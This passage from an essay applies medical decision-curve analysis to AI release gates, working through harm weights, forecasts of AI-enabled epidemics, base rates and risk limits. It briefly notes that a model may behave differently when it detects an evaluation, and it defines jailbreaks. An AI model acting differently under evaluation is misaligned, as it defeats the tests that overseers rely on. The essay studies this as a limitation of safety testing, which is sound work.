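The errors that people do notice may also be unrepresentative. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives a made-up example in which doctors use AI to read medical scans. Later reviews uncover 80% of the cancers that doctors missed because they used AI, but only 1% of the cancers that doctors found because they used it. If AI developers noticed 80% of wrongful clearances and 1% of wrongful holds, their records for the 1,000 AI models would show about two of each, when there were actually 2 wrongful clearances and 196 wrongful holds. The developers would greatly underestimate how many models the gate wrongly holds, so they might make it stricter.

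Developers can partly make up for the missing outcomes by running the test on a reference AI model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report how often the test detects the ability in them. Even these results could be misleading if the AI model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Specificity is harder to measure because developers need AI models that they know are safe.

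The difference from medicine that weakens the method most is that AI developers lack the outcome data that medical researchers use to draw decision curves. Developers can still calculate net benefit from assumed error rates, as in the illustrative example, but the result depends on those assumptions and is not evidence that the gate works.

### Degrees of danger

The gate treats every AI model as either dangerous or safe, but some dangerous models would do far more harm than others. Medicine has a similar problem with low-grade and high-grade cancers. Using an average harm weight solves the gate's problem only if the test is equally likely to catch dangerous models of every severity.

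Suppose that, of the 20 dangerous AI models, 19 have a harm weight of 50 and one has a harm weight of 1,050. The average is still 100. If the two models that the test misses are both among the milder 19, the wrongful clearances are as bad as 100 wrongful holds. The gate avoids 784 wrongful holds, so it is better than holding everything. If one of the two is the most dangerous model, the counts and the average harm weight are the same, but the wrongful clearances are as bad as 1,100 wrongful holds and the developers should have held everything.

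The simple version of the method fails here because counting errors is not enough when their severity affects whether the test catches them. One fix is to add up expected harm instead. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm from a successful attack. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the results.

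The total also depends on how the developer releases the AI model. Anterola and colleagues give public access through the developer's own servers a multiplier of 1. Restricted access gets a lower multiplier, while publishing the model weights can get a higher one, since anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one kind of release and dangerous under another. But estimating expected harm requires far more information than assigning a yes-or-no label. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber parameters as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

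Medical statisticians have also worked on decisions with more than two options. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) extends the method to predictions that inform a continuum of decisions, with an example from heart disease. A similar extension might suit developers whose options include releasing an AI model with safeguards, but they would need to know how much each option reduced harm.

### Holds as delays

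A developer that holds an AI model usually releases it eventually, just as a doctor who skips a biopsy can often do one later. The benefits lost to a wrongful hold therefore depend on how long it lasts. Suppose the harm weight of 100 was for a one-year hold and the lost benefits are proportional to the hold's length. A four-month hold loses a third as much benefit, so the harm weight rises to 300. For a three-month hold it is 400, which is above the upper limit of 392, so the developers should hold every AI model for three months whatever the test result.

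This assumes that three months is enough time to find the danger and deal with it. If it is not, the hold only postpones some of the harm. The harm weight is the benefit of a correct hold divided by the loss from a wrongful one, so a hold that prevents half as much harm has half the harm weight. A delay can also give researchers time to improve the tests. Kaivanto includes this lost opportunity in the losses from a wrongful clearance, which raises the harm weight.

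Delaying a model's release may sometimes do more harm than good. Anthropic began using its AI model Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released it publicly four months later. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from that summer, argues tentatively that the company should have released it soon after training. A company that keeps an AI model to itself can still use it to build more capable successors, and a dangerous successor might be very hard to stop by the time anyone considers releasing it. The public also has less chance to see what AI can do and prepare for it. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

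The essay accepts that delay probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse in the short term, at least for the first AI models that pose a real risk of it. It also acknowledges that public release lets competitors use the AI model to speed up their own research. The balance of these effects is uncertain, but treating a hold as a delay changes only the harm weight, not the method of net-benefit analysis. If a hold prevents less harm than it seems to, the harm weight is lower. If holding a dangerous AI model makes the outcome worse overall, the benefit of a correct hold is negative and the developer should not hold at any probability of danger.

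### One error that outweighs the rest

A single accident can end a technology's use even when its average record is good. Lehner and Yeo describe a September 2023 report on self-driving taxis from Cruise, a General Motors company. The report found that the taxis had far fewer accidents in San Francisco than human-driven ride-hail cars, including 94% fewer in which the taxi was at fault. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged them about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's license, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and later stopped investing in them.

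Lehner and Yeo's radiology example shows how such reactions can affect a decision. Using AI raises the expected value of the medical outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40, on an arbitrary scale. But the clinic's expected value with AI falls to 0.15 once they include what happens to the clinic when people discover that AI contributed to an error, so the clinic is better off without AI. An AI developer might also fear a scandal more than the public fears the harm behind it, and so hold back models too often. This is a reason to state whose losses the harm weight includes, but the formula can stay the same.

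The harm could also be far greater than in any ordinary medical error. If the harm weight is large but finite, the method still works, although the result may be that the developer should ignore the test. With a harm weight of 10,000, the developers in the example should hold every model. To justify using a gate instead, they would need a test that catches at least 99.6% of dangerous models at the same specificity.

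An infinite harm weight breaks the method. The threshold probability becomes zero, so a developer should hold every AI model that has any chance of being dangerous, however large the benefit of releasing it. Kaivanto links infinite costs to "protected values," which people refuse to trade for any amount of anything else, and argues that the costs must stay finite for the analysis to work. Someone who regards a risk of human extinction this way could not use net benefit to choose a gate. To use it, they would have to accept a small enough risk in return for a large enough benefit, and first say how small and how large.

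## Setting the harm weight: forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The developers in the illustrative example only need to know whether their harm weight lies between 11 and 392, but even a rough estimate needs some basis. A urologist can draw on experience with patients who did and didn't have biopsies, but nobody has yet seen an epidemic that an AI model helped to start, so a developer has to rely on forecasts. Epidemics make a good test case because several groups of experts have estimated how much AI would add to the risk.

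### What the experts forecast

The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. (An LLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters," people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The panel then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability, and for cases in which companies and governments had responded with safeguards.

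| Scenario | Median expert's forecast of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include defenses against "jailbreaks," which are prompts that cause an AI model to ignore its restrictions. They also include a requirement that companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, and laws requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

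Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

### Turning the forecast into a harm weight

We can compare a year of extra risk from a dangerous AI model with a year's delay to a safe one. How likely the model is to be dangerous is a separate question. The calculation needs four numbers:

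1. The added probability of an epidemic is 1.5% − 0.3%, or 1.2 percentage points a year. This comes from the forecast, but applying it to one AI model assumes that no other model would have given the same help.
2. The epidemic kills 1 million people. This is an assumption, since the forecast covers any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.
3. Each death counts as $8.75 million. This is a "value of a statistical life," which governments infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes the figure from US government guidance.
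4. Delaying a safe AI model for a year costs the public $1 billion. This is also an assumption, and there appears to be no published estimate to check it against. It would be right if 100 million people each valued the new model at $10 a year more than the one they already had.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives the expected harm from a wrongful clearance:

0.012 × 1,000,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion

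Dividing by the $1 billion cost of a wrongful hold gives a harm weight of 105 and a threshold probability of 1/106, or about 0.9%. (Strictly, the public also loses the benefits of a dangerous AI model when a developer holds it, which takes 1 off the harm weight. The difference matters only when the weight is small.)

The increase in risk has to be in percentage points, because the importance of a fivefold increase depends on the starting level. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

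The next table varies the death toll a hundredfold and holds the other numbers fixed. The last column shows the best policy given the illustrative test and 2% base rate from the release-gate example.

| Deaths | Expected harm per year | Harm weight | Threshold probability | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10.5 billion | 10.5 | 8.7% | Release everything |
| 1 million | $105 billion | 105 | 0.9% | Use the gate |
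| 10 million | $1.05 trillion | 1,050 | 0.1% | Hold everything |

The harm weight is proportional to the death toll, so the best policy is different for each row. The gate is best if the average toll is between about 104,000 and 3.7 million deaths.

Drawing on records of natural epidemics, Righetti estimates that an engineered epidemic that took off would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. The central figure of 2.5 million gives a harm weight of about 260. Most of the distributions Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore depends on a few extreme cases, about which there is very little data.

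The value placed on a life matters less than the death toll. Righetti lists figures from $1.3 million, which is scaled to people's incomes, to the $8.75 million used here. The lowest would give a harm weight of about 16, still within the range in which the gate is best. The cost of a delay could matter as much as the death toll. If a delay cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the harm weight for an epidemic with 1 million deaths would fall to 10.5, and the developers should release everything.

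The same arithmetic can show how much safeguards lower the harm weight. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the added risk would be 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 with them. With safeguards, the harm weight for an epidemic that kills 1 million people falls from 83 to about 9, which is low enough to release every AI model. But a developer could not achieve this reduction alone, because the forecast assumes that governments also regulate the sale of synthetic DNA.

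### Checking the estimate

Righetti reached a similar figure by a different method, multiplying six estimates that range from the number of people with relevant skills to the number who would die. In one scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as "satisfactory." The number of people able to make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

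Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, worth about $100 billion, so if delay costs $1 billion, the harm weight is again about 105. The match is partly luck, since Righetti's model has a smaller increase in risk but a higher death toll. Median estimates from eleven reviewers imply 6,000 extra deaths a year, which would halve the harm weight.

These figures are medians, but comparing expected losses requires averages, and a small chance of a huge death toll raises the average far more than the median. Righetti's estimate of annual deaths with AI ranges from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, a common assumption for estimates that could be many times too high or too low, the average number of extra deaths is about four times the median. The harm weight would then be over 400, and the developers should hold every AI model.

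A later survey suggests the added risk may be smaller than the first panel thought. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which beginners attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those who had only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

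The original 0.3% is more puzzling than the small reduction. AI had already matched the virologists by the time of this survey, and the first panel's median expert had said that this would raise the risk to 1.5%. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised its estimate, if anything. The two panels had different members, and the second may have expected better safeguards. People asked to imagine an advance in AI may also picture a much more dangerous world than the one they find when it arrives. If 0.3% is the total risk, AI cannot be adding more than 0.3 percentage points, so the harm weight for an epidemic with 1 million deaths is at most 26.

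Parry and colleagues also asked about a possible future trial in which 25% of participants with AI succeed, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast of risk rose to 0.7%, and this increase of 0.4 percentage points over the original figure implies a harm weight of 35. This kind of question may be the most useful to a developer because it connects the harm weight to the result of a test that someone could run.

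Forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

### Other ways to find a harm weight

A developer could avoid most of this arithmetic by asking people about the trade-off directly, as doctors do when they ask how many biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer. The equivalent question is the maximum number of AI models a person would hold back for a year to stop one dangerous one. An answer of 101 gives a harm weight of 100. The method is quick and doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life. But urologists know what a missed cancer does to a patient, while people answering a question about AI have to imagine the harm. People with the same values will give different answers if one pictures a hospital losing its computers for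 a week and another pictures a pandemic, so the question has to describe the harm. Even then the answers may be unreliable, because people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Righetti gives the example of deciding whether an event happens once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000.

Critics can see each step in a money valuation and replace the numbers they dislike. Its main bias is to leave out benefits and harms that have no obvious price. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used aviation figures to calculate the benefit that would justify one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. They warn that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. A developer that used it could underestimate how much the public loses from a delay and set the harm weight too high. It could also overestimate that loss,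 because revenue it loses to a competitor is not a loss to the public if customers get a similar product.

Panels of experts and forecasters are better suited to estimating probabilities than to deciding how much a life is worth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against the risk of biological catastrophe, uses forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants, which it considers the best estimates available. Participants made forecasts alone before joining group discussions. Experts can be wrong in both directions. The first panel expected AI to match virologists on a test later than it did, while most forecasters in the later survey overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were the least accurate, at 40% of the participants with AI succeeding,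 and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 16%, although the groups were small. A developer therefore can't correct for bias by raising or lowering every expert's estimate.

The way researchers run a panel also affects the answers. The forecasters in the later survey agreed more closely after seeing the trial results and each other's predictions, but some of them may have been deferring to the group. Righetti's reviewers read a draft of the report before giving their own numbers. This made them better informed, but Righetti acknowledges that it could have anchored them to the report's estimates.

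A public survey would be a good way to ask how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit, since the public experiences both. But people who have never thought about the subject may be swayed by the wording of the question or by recent news, and a survey in one country would leave out most of the people an epidemic could kill. A sensible compromise would be to get the probabilities from a panel and the values from the public or its representatives. Regulators can also draft a limit and then consult the public on it.

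### Borrowing a limit from another industry

Most of the regulators that Koessler and colleagues reviewed appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying saves time, but the limits are hard to transfer to AI because different types of limit can lead to opposite conclusions.

Under UK nuclear guidance, for example, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these levels, the usual British rule is that an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The AI model in the example causes 12,000 expected deaths a year. Across 8 billion people, this is a yearly risk of 1.5 in a million per person, only slightly above the broadly acceptable level.

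Limits on accidents that kill many people at once are much stricter. UK limits for transporting dangerous substances treat an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The AI model adds a 1.2% chance of an epidemic, which is 120 times as high, and the epidemic would kill at least 100 times as many people. The Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is 100,000 times stricter than the British one. The limit on individual risk is misleading here because it was designed for hazards that threaten the people near a plant, whereas an epidemic threatens everyone.

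The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is hard to apply for a different reason, because nobody knows what counts as a flight-hour for AI. The limit allows about 9 catastrophes in a million years if a released AI model counts as one aircraft flying continuously, but about 9 a year if the model holds a million conversations at a time and each counts as a flight.

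A developer also has to decide how many dangers one limit covers. US regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer that applied the combined limit separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept three times as much risk in total.

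Even a suitable limit would not be enough to calculate a harm weight, because the calculation also requires an estimate of the benefits lost during a delay. Regulators can allow more risk from an activity with greater benefits, so a limit copied from aviation or nuclear power may reflect a judgment about benefits that is wrong for AI.

### Where a catastrophe begins

Legal definitions of catastrophe are another possible starting point. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's safety framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm, which Righetti reports as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

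These definitions set a minimum level of harm, but the harm weight has to reflect the average. At $8.75 million per life, 50 deaths are worth about $440 million, less than the assumed $1 billion cost of a delay, so even an AI model that was certain to kill 50 people would have a harm weight below 1. A developer that used California's definition of danger with a harm weight of 105 would hold back too many AI models, because it would treat a model that threatened 50 people as though it could start a pandemic. Doctors face the same problem when they choose a threshold for high-grade prostate cancer and then apply it to cancers of every grade.

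These definitions are also a poor basis for inferring a value of life. Legislators and companies presumably chose round numbers to mark events that everyone would consider grave, without meaning that the harms in the two criteria were exactly equal. If the harms in California's criteria were equally bad, each death or serious injury would be valued at $20 million, more than twice the US government's figure for a death. OpenAI's criteria would imply something like $100 million.

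### Should the number make the decision?

Koessler and colleagues conclude that a risk threshold should inform a release decision but not determine it, and their reasons apply equally to a harm weight. One advantage they see in a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself, while a capability threshold may restrict a skill that turns out to be harmless. When they wrote in 2024, companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus on whether a skill could cause large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely this was, which can make the thresholds too strict. They add that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to act on its risk estimates and lets it choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

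Their main argument against relying on such limits is that estimates of AI risk are poor. Critics also object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count. They suggest starting with large-scale harms caused by single events for which no other company could be held responsible.

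The incentive to produce low estimates is a particular problem for a harm weight, because a developer could lower it using only defensible numbers. For example, assuming 100,000 deaths, a value of $3 million per life and a public cost of $2 billion for a year's delay would reduce the harm weight from 105 to 1.8.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest splitting a biological attack into steps, such as acquiring the weapon and releasing it, and having a different person estimate each one. This would make it harder for anyone to deliberately underestimate the total risk. But Righetti warns that splitting a forecast into many steps tends to make the result too low, because assessors may forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Anyone who gets through the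 difficult laboratory work, for example, is probably unusually skilled and determined.

If the number informs the decision, a company whose AI model is above the limit could have to do more testing, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too loose given its risk estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is reasonable given how uncertain the estimates are, but it makes it easier for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk, which a limit is partly meant to prevent. Having to notify a regulator would make this harder, since the company would have to defend its reasons to an outsider.

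In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favor stricter thresholds. They argue that governments and companies should prevent intolerable harms instead of waiting to respond to them. Because good data are scarce, they want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. One option they give is to require the upper end of the confidence interval for an AI model's added danger to be below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should collect more data. For models whose weights a company plans to publish, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability.

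A similar rule applied to Righetti's estimates would use the upper figure of 305,000 deaths a year. The harm weight would then be about 2,700, and the developers would have to hold every AI model. If the aim is to minimize expected losses, this is too cautious, because the harm weight already accounts for how bad an epidemic would be and the upper figure is several times the likely average.

Raman and colleagues' argument for strictness is stronger when a mistake is irreversible. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied. Raman and colleagues also want some limits to be set without taking safeguards into account, because at the time of writing users could easily bypass virtually all safeguards or remove them with further training. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more optimistic about safeguards,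 but their forecast was conditional on companies keeping the weights private. The case for a very strict limit is therefore much stronger for models with published weights than for models that a developer can monitor and withdraw.

### Whose losses count

The harm weight of 105 counts losses to the public. A developer that counted only its own losses would reach a much lower figure. Suppose a year's delay costs the developer $500 million in profit. If its AI model helped to cause an epidemic, the most it could lose is the whole value of the company, say $500 billion, and investigators might have only a 10% chance of tracing the attack to the model. Its expected loss from a wrongful clearance is then 1.2% × 10% × $500 billion, or $600 million. Dividing this by the $500 million cost of delay gives a harm weight of 1.2, so the developer would release an AI model unless the probability of danger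 was above 45%, compared with a threshold of 0.9% for the public.

Stricter liability would help only up to a point. Even if investigators were certain to trace the attack, the developer's harm weight would be just 12. If an epidemic killed 10 million people instead of 1 million, the public's harm weight would rise tenfold, but the developer's wouldn't change because the company can't lose more than it owns. Some executives may care about the public as well as profit, but outsiders can't tell how much.

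Koessler and colleagues therefore think that regulators should ideally set the limits, since they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and that companies should set them if regulators don't. Raman and colleagues similarly want governments to decide how much harm is acceptable, with advice from a wide range of people, and developers to keep their models within that limit.

Regulators could be biased too. People may blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed but are less likely to notice the benefits of a product it delayed, so the regulator could set the harm weight too high. A national regulator might set it too low by undercounting deaths abroad. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so a US regulator that counted only American deaths, but still put the cost of a delay at $1 billion, would reduce the harm weight from 105 to about 4. Koessler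 and colleagues suggest that limits for AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their products globally.

Governments could publish the value to assign to a life, the harms to count and the cost of a delay, while developers supply evidence of how much their AI models add to the risk. Developers would then have no control over the value placed on other people's losses in the harm weight. They would still produce much of the evidence about the probability of harm, so regulators would need enough access to the AI models to run their own tests.

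## Unknown base rates: one gate under three assumptions

The illustrative gate was set by assuming that 2% of comparable AI models are dangerous. Nobody knows the true figure, and a developer could reasonably believe it is much lower or much higher. The next table uses the same test and harm weight of 100 but changes the base rate. Figures are per 1,000 AI models.

| Base rate | Correct holds by the gate | Wrongful holds by the gate | Net benefit: release everything | Net benefit: use the gate | Net benefit: hold everything |
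|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 199.6 | **0** | −0.2 | −8.0 |
| 2% | 18 | 196 | 0 | **16.0** | 10.2 |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 0 | 88.2 | **91.0** |

At a base rate of 10%, 100 of the AI models are dangerous. The gate holds 90 of them, along with 180 of the 900 safe ones, so its net benefit is 90 − 180/100 = 88.2. Holding every model gives a net benefit of 100 − 900/100 = 91.0.

The best policy changes because the same test result implies a different probability of danger at each base rate. A harm weight of 100 gives a threshold probability of 0.99%. If the base rate is 0.2%, only 0.9% of the flagged AI models are dangerous, which is below the threshold, so the developers should release every model. If the base rate is 10%, 1.4% of the models that pass are dangerous, which is above the threshold, so the developers should hold every model. Both conclusions follow from the rule Hoessly derives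 for medical tests.

To find where the policy changes, let p be the base rate. The net benefit per 1,000 AI models is:

- using the gate: 900p − 200(1 − p)/100 = 902p − 2
- holding everything: 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p)/100 = 1,010p − 10
- releasing everything: 0

The gate is therefore best if the base rate is between 0.22% and 7.4%.

### Averaging over the base rates

Each of these expressions is linear in p, so the average net benefit over several possible base rates equals the net benefit at the average base rate. If the developers think the three rates in the table are equally likely, the mean is 4.1%. At that rate the gate scores 34.7 and holding everything scores 31.1, so they should use the gate. They should do the same if they are certain that the base rate is 4.1%, because the spread of the estimates doesn't affect a single choice.

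As with the epidemic forecasts, the figure to use is the mean, not the middle estimate of 2%. The 10% rate accounts for 82% of the mean. Even so, holding everything would become the best policy only if the developers were at least about 71% confident in the 10% rate, with the rest of their belief split equally between the other two rates.

The gate is the best policy at only one of the three rates, so it has a one in three chance of being the right choice. It still has the highest average because it falls short of the best policy by only 0.2 at the lowest rate and 2.8 at the highest. Holding everything falls short by 8.0 at the lowest rate and 5.8 at the middle one.

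### Counting the same probability twice

The chance that a dangerous AI model leads to harm belongs in the harm weight, not in the base rate. In the epidemic example, the harm weight of 105 already included the 1.2 percentage points that a dangerous model added to the annual probability of an epidemic.

Suppose an official argues that 2% of AI models are dangerous and that each of these has only a 1.2% chance of causing an epidemic, so the base rate is 0.024%. This would be acceptable if the official also raised the harm weight to 8,750, the value for an epidemic that is certain to happen. But an official who keeps the harm weight at 105, which already includes the 1.2%, counts that chance twice.

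| Where the 1.2% is counted | Base rate | Harm weight | Expected harm per AI model, in wrongful holds | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm weight only | 2% | 105 | 2.1 | Use the gate |
| Base rate only | 0.024% | 8,750 | 2.1 | Use the gate |
| Both | 0.024% | 105 | 0.025 | Release everything |
| Neither | 2% | 8,750 | 175 | Hold everything |

Counting the probability twice makes the expected harm 83 times too small, and leaving it out makes it 83 times too large. The first row uses the better method, because a test can detect whether an AI model has a dangerous ability but not whether anyone will succeed in using it. The second row counts it as an error to hold back a dangerous AI model that, by chance, would have caused no epidemic.

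The base rate and the harm weight may still be related. If AI models turn out to be dangerous more often than expected, each dangerous one may also do more harm than expected, and then the two averages are not enough to choose between the gate and holding everything. Suppose the harm weight is 20 if the base rate is 0.2%, 50 if it is 2%, and 230 if it is 10%. The average harm weight is still 100, but holding everything now does slightly better than the gate, because the harm weight is highest when dangerous AI models are most common.

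### Tests calibrated on known cases

Medical researchers often have to get a base rate from outside their own data. In a case-control study, they choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit, so the share of participants with the disease doesn't show how common it is. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) explains that such a study can still provide estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the prevalence has to come from another source. When the prevalence is unknown, the paper suggests drawing decision curves for several plausible values, or fixing the threshold and plotting net benefit against prevalence. The table of three base rates is a small version of the second approach.

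A developer that tests its evaluation on reference AI models is running a case-control study. Suppose it builds 10 AI models with a dangerous ability and 10 without. The illustrative test flags 9 of the first group and 2 of the second, so 82% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 2%, only 8.4% of its flags would be correct. A developer that mistook the 50% rate in its sample for the base rate would conclude that it should hold every model.

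This mistake happens in medicine. The decision curve in *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* uses a sepsis rate of 33.8%, although the realistic figure for an emergency department is 5% to 15%. The paper acknowledges that this inflates the net benefit. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* compares prediction rules built from cohort and case-control data. In the cohort, where researchers follow a whole group of patients, 14% to 15% of those in the top fifth for predicted risk had an asthma attack, compared with 49% to 64% in the case-control data.

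Sensitivity and specificity can change along with the base rate, so replacing only the base rate is not always enough. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Researchers first try it on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from an orthopedic clinic, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the general population, where more people are near the border between infected and healthy, sensitivity is 72% and specificity 92%. If 10% of patients are infected, the chance that a positive result is correct is 78% using the clinic figures but 50% using the general-population figures.

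Reference AI models may also be unusually easy to catch, particularly if the developer trained them to have the dangerous ability and they don't hide it. At the mean base rate of 4.1%, the gate beats holding everything only if its sensitivity is at least 81%. If the test catches 90% of reference models but only 70% of dangerous models in practice, holding everything is better than using the gate.

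The averaging shortcut also works only if accuracy is the same at every base rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues show that a test often has higher sensitivity and lower specificity where a disease is more common. If the same is true of tests for AI models, developers have to calculate net benefit separately for each base rate, using the accuracy they expect at that rate, and then average the results.

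### Past releases are a poor guide

A developer could try to estimate the base rate from its own earlier releases, but each new AI model tends to be more capable than the last, as Irregular's comparison of two OpenAI models showed.

Suppose the chance that a new AI model is dangerous starts at 0.2% and doubles with each release. Over six releases the chance averages 2.1%, which would favor using the gate. For the seventh release it is 12.8%, which favors holding the model whatever the test result. The developer would probably not have noticed the trend, because it had an 88% chance of getting through the first six releases without a dangerous one.

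Past releases also had safeguards, so an AI model that did no harm may still have been dangerous without them. Past harm can overstate an ability's current danger if defenders have since repaired the weaknesses it exploited.

A better reference class would be AI models with similar test scores, used by similar people against similar defenses. This class may be empty for the most capable new model, and the developer would then have to rely on forecasts or on evidence about the steps an attacker would need to take.

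### Bayesian decision curves

Bayesian statistics can combine such forecasts with whatever data exist. The analyst starts with a "prior," a probability distribution that describes what they believe about an unknown number, and updates it as evidence arrives. Cruz and Korthauer (2024), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, do this for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Their software draws thousands of plausible combinations of the three, calculates each policy's net benefit for every combination, and counts how often each policy has the highest net benefit. The prevalence data can come from a separate study. The usual correction for a case-control study uses a single figure for prevalence, whereas this method's results reflect the uncertainty about it.

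When data are scarce, the prior largely determines the answer. The software's default prior treats every base rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If a developer started with that prior and then confirmed that ten AI models in a row were safe, its mean estimate of the base rate would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%, and it should hold everything. If it instead started with a mean of 2% and gave that belief as much weight as evidence from 50 AI models, its estimate after the same ten would be 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and it should use the gate. A developer that uses this method therefore has to publish and defend its prior.

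### Should uncertainty delay the decision?

Statisticians disagree about what to do when the best policy is uncertain. In 2008, Vickers and colleagues proposed 95% confidence intervals for net benefit, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. But in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, including Vickers, call the use of such intervals for a measure of this kind "highly questionable."

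Their example is a rule that predicts which heart attack patients will die within 30 days, tested on 500 patients. At a threshold of 2%, its net benefit is 0.0020 higher than that of giving everyone aggressive treatment, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0050 to 0.0055. Requiring the interval to exclude zero would mean rejecting the rule, even though it has a 76% chance of being the better policy. Doctors still have to choose a treatment for each patient, so rejecting the rule would probably lead to worse decisions.

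Cruz and Korthauer describe two ways to act under uncertainty and endorse neither. A risk-neutral user should adopt the policy with the highest expected net benefit and treat uncertainty only as a reason for more research. A risk-averse user may wait for more data before changing established practice, since changing too early can cause irrecoverable losses. In an ovarian cancer example from their 2023 preprint, a prediction rule has a 74% chance of being better than the existing test at a threshold of 41%. A risk-neutral user would switch to the rule, but a risk-averse user might not.

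Waiting is harder to define for an AI release, because there may be no established practice to continue. Demanding strong evidence for a change favors the default, whether that is to release or to hold, so the choice of default could matter more than the evidence.

### What it is worth to know the base rate

Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest measuring how much net benefit is lost to uncertainty. The "expected value of perfect information" is the average net benefit of choosing after learning the truth, minus the net benefit of the best choice available now. For the heart attack rule it is 0.0005. This is small for one patient, but the United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year. If doctors used the rule for all of them, the loss from uncertainty would be equivalent to 400 missed patients or 19,600 unnecessary treatments a year.

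The calculation for the gate uses the three equally likely base rates. Developers who knew the true rate would release everything at 0.2%, use the gate at 2%, and hold everything at 10%. Their average net benefit would be:

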